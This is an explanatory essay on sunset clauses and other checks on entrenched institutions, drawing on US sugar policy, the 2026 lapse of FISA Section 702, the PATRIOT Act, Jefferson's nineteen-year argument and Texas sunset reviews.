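# Sunset Clauses and Other Checks on Self-Perpetuating Institutions

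## What keeps institutions going and what can be limited

A self-perpetuating institution is an organisation or rule whose own workings keep it going, whether or not anyone wants it to continue or it still serves its purpose. Farm subsidies, government agencies, charitable endowments and companies can all be self-perpetuating. Societies have long tried to limit such institutions. The Roman Republic granted the power to levy special taxes for a fixed time only. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and from 1976 many American states passed laws that abolish agencies on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them. Other limits apply to corporate charters, tied-up property, office-holders and the size of firms. A newer question is whether any of these limits would work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many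 steps by using tools, accounts or other software.

An institution is entrenched when it has become very difficult to remove. Long life alone does not prove entrenchment. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) compares Social Security, the US public pension, with the law against homicide. Both have lasted, but nobody calls the homicide law entrenched, because people still want it. Social Security is entrenched only if a present majority would not enact it again in its current form and an organised group of beneficiaries stops that majority from changing or repealing it. Levinson and Sachs acknowledge that the programme may simply be popular.

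Two questions therefore help in judging whether an institution is entrenched: whether a majority that wanted to remove it could, and whether removing it now is harder than creating it was. The answers can differ. An unpopular incumbent whom voters cannot remove looks entrenched by the first test, but not by the second if she had to beat an equally advantaged predecessor, because removing her is then no harder than electing her was.

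No legal barrier protects Social Security from repeal. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on politics instead, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. The forces that sustain the programme would work much the same even if he had not meant it to last.

### How an institution lasts without anyone seeking power

The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, explains why the few usually prevail when a programme pays them a lot and charges everyone else a little. If two firms would share a subsidy equally, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, which may well be worth the money. With a million beneficiaries, each gets a millionth of the benefit of its own effort, and would receive that share anyway if others did the work. So small groups organise and large ones mostly do not, unless they find a reward or penalty that depends on whether each individual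 contributes. American farm organisations solve this by deducting dues from the rebates that farm co-operatives pay. Consumers have nothing similar, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belong to a body that works mainly in their interest.

US sugar policy shows how lopsided the stakes can get. The federal government keeps sugar prices up by restricting imports, capping domestic sales and giving processors loans that they can settle by handing over the sugar they pledged as collateral. In *Sugar Program* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that each of about 14,000 sugar farms gains an average of roughly $100,000 to $190,000 a year, while the policy costs each consumer an average of $3 to $10 a year. The official count treats every rental arrangement as a separate farm, so there are fewer growers than farms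 and the typical gain per grower is larger. Few consumers will write to a legislator over such a small loss, even though losses across the economy exceed gains by around $1 billion a year.

The American Sugar Alliance, which represents producers, disputes these estimates. It argues that GAO used discredited studies and that food manufacturers keep any savings from cheaper sugar instead of passing them on to shoppers. If the Alliance is right about the savings, the people who pay for the programme include large companies that can lobby against it, and scattered costs explain less of its survival than Olson's argument suggests. GAO's own estimate of the consumers' share of the cost ranges widely, from 42% to 97%.

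Then people come to depend on the institution. Workers who expect a public pension save less by other means, and staff, suppliers and clients build careers and businesses around an agency. Anyone who wants to close it has to deal with all of them. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) lists the costs of closing an agency: severance pay, relocation and job counselling for staff, money to placate clients, and spending that other politicians demand in return for their votes. The savings may be small, because the work often continues elsewhere. When Republicans proposed to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress in 1996 that most of its programmes would continue under any arrangement. She had an interest in saying so, but she could cite a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier proposal, which found savings of only $3.5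 million, from eliminating her own office and staff. Similarly, Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions (Lewis, 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*).

Ending an agency can also require several bodies to agree. A president can often undo an agency that a president set up by order. Ending an agency created by statute takes a new statute, which both houses of Congress and the president must normally approve. Lewis adds that agencies created by statute are better placed to win allies on the committees that authorise and fund them. Congress can make an agency still harder to end by giving its administrators fixed terms and writing their qualifications into law, devices that *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) discusses. Carpenter and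 Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end under divided government, when no single party held both Congress and the presidency.

Sometimes an arrangement continues even though hardly anyone would resist changing it, because changing it is nobody's urgent task. The United States divides part of its sugar import quota among countries by a method that uses 40-year-old data. GAO found in 2023 that the responsible agencies had not considered alternatives. They agreed to do so, but GAO still listed the work as unfinished in spring 2026.

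Finally, selection can make surviving agencies look built to last, even if none of them became more durable and nobody planned the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 agencies start together, 50 with a 2% chance of ending each year and 50 with a 20% chance. After twenty years, about 33 of the first group remain and, on average, fewer than one of the second. Selection is partly why researchers disagree about whether government agencies are in effect immortal. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who started from agencies that already existed in 1923, counted 27 closures among 421. Lewis, who included agencies that opened and closed within his period, found that about 60% of 426 had ended by 1997.

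### What a check can limit

None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith, so replacing the people in charge will often change little. A designer has to choose what to limit about the institution, and there are five main candidates.

- Authority: a sunset clause ends a law, power, rule or agency on a set date unless the responsible body renews it.
- Legal existence: a charter, the legal grant that creates a corporation and sets its powers, can also fix the date on which the corporation ends.
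- Property: limits on perpetual trusts and endowments restrict how long a donor can tie assets to one purpose.
- Tenure: a term limit caps how long or how often one person may hold an office.
- Size: antitrust law lets courts and regulators restrain or break up a firm that dominates its market.

A limit on one of these can leave the rest untouched. A term limit replaces the director but leaves the agency in place. An expiry date on a subsidy does not remove the wealth and lobbying organisation that its recipients have built up in the meantime. The checks also differ in how much effort they need once they are in place. Limits on authority, legal existence, property and tenure can all take effect automatically on a set date, whereas antitrust works only if somebody brings a case. The shortage of motivated opponents that let the firm become entrenched can also mean that nobody does.

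### Changing the default

By default, meaning if nobody acts, a permanent law continues and a law with an expiry date ends. With an expiry date, supporters have to assemble a coalition to renew the law, instead of opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

Suppose a legislature considers a permanent body once in every review cycle and passes a bill to abolish it in 5% of cycles. The body's chance of surviving five cycles is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the same body had an expiry date and the renewal bill failed in 15% of cycles, that chance would be 0.85^5, or about 44%. In general, if the chance of ending in each cycle is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

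Renewal is likely to fail more often than abolition succeeds, even if the same politicians vote on both, for two reasons. A bill that nobody pushes does not pass, and the bodies involved may disagree. Suppose three bodies must each consent, and each independently wants the institution gone in 10% of cycles. All three agree to abolish it in 0.1% of cycles, but at least one blocks renewal in about 27%. In practice, parties make the votes correlated, so the gap is narrower. If a single decision-maker always voted and was never indifferent, there would be no gap and the expiry date would have no effect.

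A sunset clause can even make an institution more likely to survive. If legislators routinely renew the institution without really examining whether it should continue, the chance that renewal fails might drop to 2% a cycle. Its chance of surviving five cycles would then be about 90%, compared with 77% for the permanent body, provided that opponents wait for each expiry date instead of pressing for repeal in between.

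The sugar programme is a warning against relying on expiry dates, since it has had them all along. Congress set up its current form in 1981 and has reauthorised it in successive farm bills. In 1993 GAO recommended that Congress gradually lower the rate at which the government lends against sugar, but the 1996 Farm Act did not do so. In July 2025 Congress extended the programme through 2031 and raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound, part of what the Department of Agriculture, USDA (2025), calls the first meaningful increase in 40 years. An expiry date obliges supporters to argue for renewal, but sugar growers have every reason to do that, and they can use a bill that has to pass anyway to ask for more.

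The survival figures also assume the same chance of survival in every cycle, whatever happened before, but there is good reason to doubt this. Using data on US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of termination rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work and then declines. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its failures, which are rare, and wait for evidence before closing it because closure is costly and hard to reverse. The older view was that an agency is in most danger at birth and grows steadily safer. If reviews follow the pattern Carpenter and Lewis found, an agency is at greater risk in a year-five review than in a year-thirty one. However, their data cover abolition, and renewal votes may follow a different pattern.

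Political conditions also affect an agency's chance of survival. Lewis found that agencies face a higher risk of being closed when their opponents gain power. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk is lower when the deficit is high, which makes sense because closing an agency costs money up front.

Averaging failure rates across dissimilar institutions causes a different error. Suppose half of a group never fail renewal and the other half fail it 30% of the time. The average failure rate in the first cycle is still 15%, but about 58% of the group survive five cycles, instead of the 44% that a uniform 15% rate would give. This is because the vulnerable institutions tend to end early and the safe ones remain. An evaluator who extrapolates from the first round of reviews will therefore expect too many endings later on.

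### The case for permanence

Most of the value of some institutions comes from their survival. Levinson and Sachs give respectable reasons for entrenchment. It can protect a good policy from short-sighted decisions, help people coordinate, and spare a society from repeating the same political fights.

Promises are the clearest case. If a worker is 25 years from retirement and her public pension comes up for renewal every five years, with a 15% chance of failing each time as in the hypothetical above, the chance that it still exists when she retires is 44%. A sensible worker would save as though it might not exist, so the programme would lose much of its purpose before any legislature voted against renewing it. The same applies to lenders and anyone else who must commit money now in exchange for something later.

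Minorities have a related complaint, because a protection that lapses unless a majority renews it depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. After Reconstruction, as Levinson and Sachs recount, Southern Democrats used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to disfranchise virtually all black voters in the South. A voting right that needed periodic renewal by the legislatures elected under those conditions would have been unlikely to survive. But the same history counts against permanence in general, because the disfranchisement was itself a form of entrenchment that kept the party in power for generations. The history supports durable rights against those in power, but it doesn't justify shielding an agency or a subsidy from review.

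Critics of entrenchment object that it lets the "dead hand" of the past govern people who never agreed to the arrangement and may face different circumstances. The need to plan is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems, because a fixed term can also allow planning. McEowen (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, argues that extending the sugar programme through 2031 gives growers the stability they need for long-term planning and investment. If so, a programme with an expiry date can provide that stability. Investors need a term long enough to recover their investment and confidence that nobody will cut it short, and a fixed term can provide both. Pensions and basic rights need more than a fixed term, since the people who rely on them will still need them after the review date.

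## Writing an expiry date into a law or power

A drafter who wants a law to end unless it is renewed must decide what expires, after how long, what happens to activity already under way, who may renew the law, and whether it ends automatically or only if officials miss a review. The other choices can matter more than the expiry date. In June 2026, the US Congress let a major surveillance power expire, but the surveillance continued because Congress had written a clause for that situation.

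### What expires

An expiry date can apply to a whole statute or to a few of its provisions. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and put an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance provisions, leaving the rest permanent. Limiting the expiry date to some provisions focuses attention on the powers that worried legislators most, but nobody has to reconsider the others.

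A law that grants a power often contains the safeguards on it too, so a broad expiry clause can end both. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the section's expiry clause covered all of the Act's Title VII. That title also contains the sections that require a court order before an agency targets an American overseas. A drafter who wants the safeguards to outlast the power has to put them outside the part of the law that expires.

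Ending one authority also does not stop officials from looking for another. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### How long

Thomas Jefferson tried to work out from first principles how long a law should last. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), he argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" (reprinted in the Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, 2025).

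The number came from mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at death of 23,994 people. Jefferson's calculation goes as follows:

- Imagine a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the tables. Its population stays constant at 617,703.
- Each year 10,675 people turn 21, and at any moment 348,417 people are over that age.
- Of the adults alive on a given day, half will be dead after 18 years and 8 months, or 19 years to the nearest whole number.

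Once half the adults who were alive when a law passed have died, people who have since come of age must make up the other half, since the number of adults does not change. From then on, most adults live under a law they had no part in making. How long this takes depends heavily on how long people live. If everyone died at exactly 80, adults would be spread evenly between 21 and 80, and half of them would be dead after 29.5 years.

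In 1789, Jefferson made the argument about defaults from the previous section. He anticipated the objection that a generation which dislikes an old law can simply repeal it. He replied that the power of repeal would be equivalent to an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, and no form of government allows that. Factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to get past various checks. He concluded that a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

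Madison replied in February 1790 that a constitution that ended on a fixed date would risk an interval with no government, and that frequent revision would deprive it of the respect that comes with age. He also argued that one generation may borrow for the benefit of the next, as Americans had done to win their independence. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises his point that the improvements made by the dead are a debt on the living who enjoy them.

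Madison's objection to expiring ordinary laws was more practical. Most property rights depend on law, so they would vanish unless legislators renewed those laws in time. As each deadline approached, property would lose value, and people who wanted to renew the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Madison preferred to infer consent to a law if a majority had not repealed it. He added that Jefferson also had to rely on tacit consent, since majority rule itself binds people who never agreed to it.

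Madison seems right to oppose a general expiry date for all laws, and no modern legislature has adopted one. But his reply does little to answer Jefferson's point about obstruction. If a small group can block repeal, a law's survival is poor evidence that the majority consents to it. That leaves a case for expiry dates on laws whose repeal organised interests are likely to block and which few people have arranged their lives around.

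For those laws, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is a more useful guide to setting the term than the lifespan of a generation. Gersen treats a temporary law as a decision made in stages. Legislators often know little when they respond to a newly recognised risk, so they should commit for a short period and decide again when they know more. On this view, the term should be long enough for evidence to come in. If a programme takes three years to set up, a two-year term would force a decision before there was any evidence of its effects.

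### What happens to activity under way

Expiry can interrupt investigations, contracts and payments, and can expose people to lawsuits for continuing what was lawful the day before. A savings clause prevents this by letting activity that was already authorised continue after the law expires. A broad clause can let almost all of that activity continue, as it did with Section 702.

Section 702 works through annual certifications. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. Once it does, the government sends directives to the companies. The court does not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA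 Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search the results for Americans' communications without a warrant. Most disputes over renewal are about those searches.

Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date and has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024 for two years. In spring 2026 its leaders could not agree on a long renewal and passed two short ones. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that by early June a three-year extension looked possible, with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for using his post to attack the president's perceived foes, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while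 Pulte was in line to oversee it.

On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Members then left for a recess, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day.

This was hardly the careful re-examination that sunset clauses are meant to prompt. The House had not found that the programme was useless or that its costs were too high. Still, distrust of the person about to take charge of a power is a fair reason not to renew it. Under a permanent law, the Democrats would have had to pass a repeal through a Congress that their opponents controlled.

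Surveillance continued because of the law's transition provisions. Any order, authorisation or directive that the government already holds "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The court had approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so collection can run until 17 March 2027. Title VII continues to apply to the surviving directives, so companies keep their protection from lawsuits and the court can still compel them to comply. A certification approves procedures rather than named individuals, so the agencies are not limited to the people they were watching in June.

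The lapse will therefore have its main effect only when the certification runs out. After that, the Congressional Research Service says, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering as many targets as in 2025 would mean applying for orders on more than 900 a day for a year. Some current targets would probably not qualify, because Section 702 has no such probable-cause requirement. Unless Congress acts, the programme cannot continue in anything like its present form.

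### Was the lapse dangerous?

Supporters of renewal worried about how companies would behave in the meantime. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said nobody had tested the savings clause in court and Congress was gambling with a "life-or-death issue". Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair, thought companies would lose their protection from liability and might stop co-operating. Michigan Public reports a government figure that Section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily briefing. Even a gap of a few weeks could therefore matter.

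Privacy advocates thought these warnings were meant to push legislators into renewing the law without reforms. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), which the advocacy group published before the lapse, cites a 2008 case in which the surveillance court held that a directive Yahoo had refused to comply with was still valid, even though the predecessor of Section 702 had expired. Congress later strengthened the clause. A company that refuses now faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that complies keeps its legal protection.

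The Brennan Center has the stronger legal argument. Crawford feared liability, but the text of the law keeps the protection in place for surviving directives. Himes was right that no court had ruled on this exact clause, but the 2008 ruling concerned very similar wording. The appeals court upheld that ruling, though it did not address whether the lower court still had jurisdiction after the lapse.

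Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, made a more careful case for renewal. He said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove with a vote. This is hard to dispute if an extension has no drawbacks, but for the reformers, each extension without changes prolonged the warrantless searches they objected to and lost them a chance to bargain.

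Collection continued after 12 June. This is strong evidence against the prediction that the agencies would "go dark" at once, but little evidence about what would happen after March 2027.

### The position in December 2026

The section was still lapsed in early December. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore it, warning that delay put lives at risk. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal.

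The savings clause moved the real deadline from June 2026 to March 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the election between those dates and take over in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the power before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. Demand Progress also expects reformers to have more leverage in the new Congress, according to its *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), which announces a letter from the group and 26 others against using the defence bill to renew the power. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the searches, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

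The clause kept the programme going, which took away the supporters' best argument for an immediate vote and let Congress go months without deciding anything. Earlier deadlines did produce some change. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the FBI was already using those procedures, so the fall cannot all be due to the statute.

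This clause is awkward for a drafter because the government can seek a year-long certification shortly before the expiry date, in effect adding up to a year to whatever date Congress chooses. A tighter version could end every surviving authorisation within, say, 90 days of expiry, allowing an orderly wind-down without preserving most of the power.

The PATRIOT Act's savings clause lets the expired powers continue for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the expiry date. It is narrower than Section 702's clause because the government cannot use the powers in a wholly new case. But it has no end date, and a counter-terrorism investigation can stay open for many years.

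### Renewed many times, or allowed to end

The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates show how temporary powers can become permanent. Sixteen of its provisions were due to end in December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and orders for business records. It also kept renewing a 2004 power to monitor suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group.

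In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress had renewed that power in 2010 and 2011 with little public debate about bulk collection, which the government kept secret. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the three powers lapsed for a day, and the law that restored them ended the bulk programme. The earlier deadlines had been just as firm, but by 2015 legislators and the public knew how the business-records power was being used. The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on another renewal.

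The federal assault weapons ban took effect in 1994 and expired on 13 September 2004, at the end of its ten-year term. It prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, though people could keep the ones they already owned. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never brought one to a vote.

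The ban had little need for a savings clause, because when a prohibition ends there is no authorised activity to wind down. A general federal statute already let prosecutors pursue offences committed before a temporary law expired.

Sugar growers are few, organised and certain to campaign for every renewal of their programme, whereas the ban was meant to benefit the general public and was opposed by one of the strongest lobbies in Washington. If Olson's account of why small groups prevail is right, expiry dates will tend to remove laws whose benefits are widely spread and spare those that pay a few people well, which is nearly the opposite of what most advocates of sunset clauses want. Two cases cannot establish this, but a drafter should ask who will campaign for renewal before adding an expiry date to a law whose benefits are widely spread.

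### Who may renew, and by what vote

An expiry date is a weak check if the holder of the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, which requires only a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades.

Renewal by the legislature takes more effort, and a drafter can vary how much. In most years, both Houses of Parliament can extend the British statute that governs the armed forces for a further year by approving a short order. After about five years, Parliament has to pass a new Act, which reopens the whole text. Members are unlikely to look closely at the annual orders, so most of the checking has to happen in the fifth year.

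The majority required for renewal also matters. If it is two-thirds, just over a third of the members can end the law. This may suit a dangerous emergency power, but it would be a bad rule for a law that protects a minority's civil rights.

Attaching renewal to an unrelated bill weakens any of these designs, because members who oppose renewal have to vote against the whole bill. A legislature could require a separate vote on each renewal. In the US, however, a later statute can override an earlier one, so the requirement would last only as long as members wanted to keep it.

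### Automatic or contingent expiry

In the examples so far, a law or power expires unless somebody votes for or signs a renewal. Expiry can also depend on whether officials carried out a review, or on what the review found. Using a review this way appeals to people who want to clear out old regulations, since a legislature has no time to vote on thousands of them.

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that would make most of its regulations expire unless it assessed them in time. Each regulation would expire on the latest of three dates: five years after the year the new rule took effect, ten years after the year the department issued the regulation, or ten years after its last assessment. The secretary could postpone expiry once, by up to a year.

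The Mercatus Center's *HHS's Innovative New Sunset Regulation*, a favourable account of the proposal, describes a two-step review. Officials would first assess whether a regulation had a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities and, if it did, review it in full. A 1980 statute already required periodic reviews of this kind, and the threat of expiry would force the department to do them. Mercatus expected large benefits and modest costs.

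The rule never took effect. Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, the new Biden administration postponed the rule twice, and then HHS (2022) withdrew it. About 12,400 of the department's 18,000 sections of regulations were over ten years old and would have come up for review in the first five years, which is 2,480 a year, or about ten every working day. The original analysis assumed 3 to 10 hours per assessment, but the department now estimated 40 to 100 and concluded that staff would have to neglect other public health work or let regulations lapse unexamined.

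The 2022 estimates came from an administration with different views on regulation, and nobody has tested either set in practice. One supporter of the rule reasonably replied that if the backlog is already too big to review, it will be bigger in ten years, but that is a reason to start with the most costly regulations and stagger the deadlines. Reviewing 18,000 sections over ten years would mean 1,800 reviews a year even if they were spread evenly, and Jefferson's 19 years would still mean about 950.

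When officials fail to review a regulation by the deadline, it expires, which hurts the patients, companies and states that rely on it. Officials who dislike a regulation could get rid of it by doing nothing, without giving reasons that a court could examine. HHS concluded in 2022 that ending thousands of regulations without considering each one would be unlawful. No court had decided the question by then, because the lawsuit was on hold at both sides' request.

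President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which directs energy and environmental agencies to insert an expiry date into many of their regulations. The date is one year ahead for existing regulations and at most five years ahead for new ones. Before a regulation expires, the agency must invite public comment on its costs and benefits, and can then extend the date by up to five years at a time. Amending a regulation does not reset its expiry date, so an agency cannot avoid review that way.

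The agencies have been cautious. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (2025), issued its rule effective 5 December 2025. Under the order's one-year timetable, the regulations it covered were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them. Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* explains that the rule covered only 53 regulations out of potentially hundreds. The commission left out any it considered necessary to its statutory duties.

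The Department of Energy chose 21 parts of its regulations, ranging from traffic control at the Nevada Test Site to protections for contractors' employees. It withdrew its rule in July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). One objector had pointed out that the regulations could expire even if the department never held the promised public comment period. An identical proposal is still pending under the slower, ordinary procedure.

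Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes a type of sunset clause under which regulations would not expire simply because no one renewed them. At regular intervals, an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would compare the actual costs and benefits of its economically significant regulations. If a regulation's costs exceeded its benefits, the agency would have to rescind it, modify it, or justify it again with an updated analysis. Manns suggests starting with a pilot study.

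This puts the burden on the agency instead of the people who depend on the regulation, and limits the work to regulations with large economic effects. It also weakens the threat, because an agency that wants to keep a regulation can write a new justification. If nobody tests those justifications seriously, renewal could become routine, with more paperwork. An inspector general may also find it easier to measure a company's compliance costs than the illnesses a regulation prevented.

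### Expiry as a bargaining chip

Legislators often add an expiry date because they need the votes. Suppose a member thinks a measure has a 40% chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 60% chance of doing one unit of harm a year. Over ten years, a permanent law has an expected value of 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2, so the member votes no. Now suppose the measure expires after two years, its effects are clear by then, and Congress renews it only if it works. The expected value becomes 2 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 8 = +2.8, and the member votes yes.

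The bargain depends on Congress letting a bad law expire. If *r* is the chance that Congress renews the law after seeing it do harm, the expected value falls to 2.8 − 4.8*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds about 58%. A member who remembers that 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary provisions became permanent might put *r* quite high.

Expiry dates helped to win support for both the PATRIOT Act and the assault weapons ban, which passed the House in May 1994 by 216 votes to 214. They can also get a bill around procedural obstacles. Under Senate rules, a tax cut that adds to deficits beyond the budget period is hard to pass without 60 votes, so Congress wrote the 2001 tax cuts to expire after about a decade. It made most of them permanent in January 2013. Because an expiry date can help pass a law that might otherwise have failed, sunset clauses can leave a country with more legislation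 instead of less.

The tactic does not always work. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A draft federal bill in 2026 proposed to pre-empt state AI laws for three years. A shorter term reassures members who fear locking in a mistake, but it does less for those who expect the harm to come early. AI changes so fast that three years without state laws could cover the period when those laws would matter most.

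## Reviewing agencies before they expire

An expiry date forces legislators to vote on an agency they may know little about. Many American states therefore add a sunset review, in which officials evaluate the agency before the vote and recommend whether it should continue.

### Colorado's law and its spread

William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the late 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that no agency should last more than ten years, because the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" at the idea, but Roosevelt did not act on it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces the modern version to the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group that had struggled to reform the state's regulatory boards. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976.

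Common Cause then campaigned for similar laws across the country. Its founding chairman, John Gardner, told a Senate subcommittee that agencies should end automatically unless legislators re-created them, and that reviews should take place every six or eight years. He also wanted legislatures to phase the system in, review related agencies together and protect staff from arbitrary closures. Nineteen states passed sunset laws in 1977 alone, and 36 had done so by 1982.

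Daniels found in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that the early adopters of sunset laws were often states that were slow to take up other new policies. He suggests that states with highly professional legislatures had less need of a new way to watch over the executive. But part-time legislators with few staff find it hard to keep up a programme of detailed reviews. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them, and most of those 12 had weak legislatures.

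In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws and at least 13 whose laws had been repealed, suspended or become inactive. Florida eliminated its sunset statute in 2011. That same year Nevada, which had earlier dropped its sunset law, set up a subcommittee to review its boards at least once every ten years.

### How a Texas review works

Texas passed its law in 1977 and has one of the most extensive systems. The legislature writes an expiry date into the law for each agency, typically 12 years after the last renewal. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the reviews, has 131 agencies on its schedule and expects to evaluate an average of 22 every two years. The commission consists of five senators, five members of the state House and two members of the public, with a staff of about 30. A review goes as follows:

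1. The agency submits a self-evaluation report on its own problems and opportunities.
2. The commission's staff spend three to eight months examining the agency. They ask first whether the state still needs it, and only then how well it works. They interview its employees, take views from the public and interest groups, and look at what other states do.
3. The staff publish a report with recommendations.
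4. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify.
5. About a month later, the commission votes on each recommendation, including whether to continue or abolish the agency. It can change the staff's proposals or add its own.
6. Lawyers turn the decisions into a sunset bill, which goes through the legislature like any other bill.

If no bill passes to continue the agency, it has one year to wind up its affairs. It keeps its full powers during that year, and then its property and records go to another state agency. The final date is known in advance, unlike under the clause that kept Section 702 surveillance going. A few bodies, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed but cannot be abolished through this process.

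Texas legislators also pass a "sunset safety net bill" each session to keep a long list of agencies going, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) explains. That year the safety net bill left out the State Board of Plumbing Examiners, and the board's own bill failed. The board's bill would have moved its work to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which already oversaw more than two dozen other professions. The Texas Tribune reported resistance from members of the plumbing industry. Representative Senfronia Thompson had won an amendment delaying the move until 2021. When negotiators for the two chambers removed the amendment, she opposed the final bill, and the House narrowly rejected it.

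The board was now due to close, and the state's plumbing licence law was due to expire with it. Chris Paddie, the sunset commission's vice-chair, wrote on Twitter that "you shouldn't call the bluff of someone who isn't bluffing" (quoted by the trade news site Construction Citizen). Two and a half weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott suspended the abolition by executive order. He used a power to set aside certain procedural rules that would hinder the response to a disaster, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Extend Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners*. The disaster was Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017. A drafter who wants termination to remain the default should check which emergency powers can override it.

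### The Texas record

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews in Texas since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 (about 9%) but transferred their functions or merged them into other bodies. The other 84% of reviews did not lead to abolition.

These are shares of reviews, and the same agency can be reviewed three or four times in half a century. If every review carried a 7% chance of outright abolition, about a quarter of agencies would be abolished within four reviews (1 − 0.93^4). The real figure depends on how much the risk varies between agencies. The total also includes reviews of bodies that the legislature could not abolish, so the abolition rate for the agencies it could abolish is higher than the overall rate.

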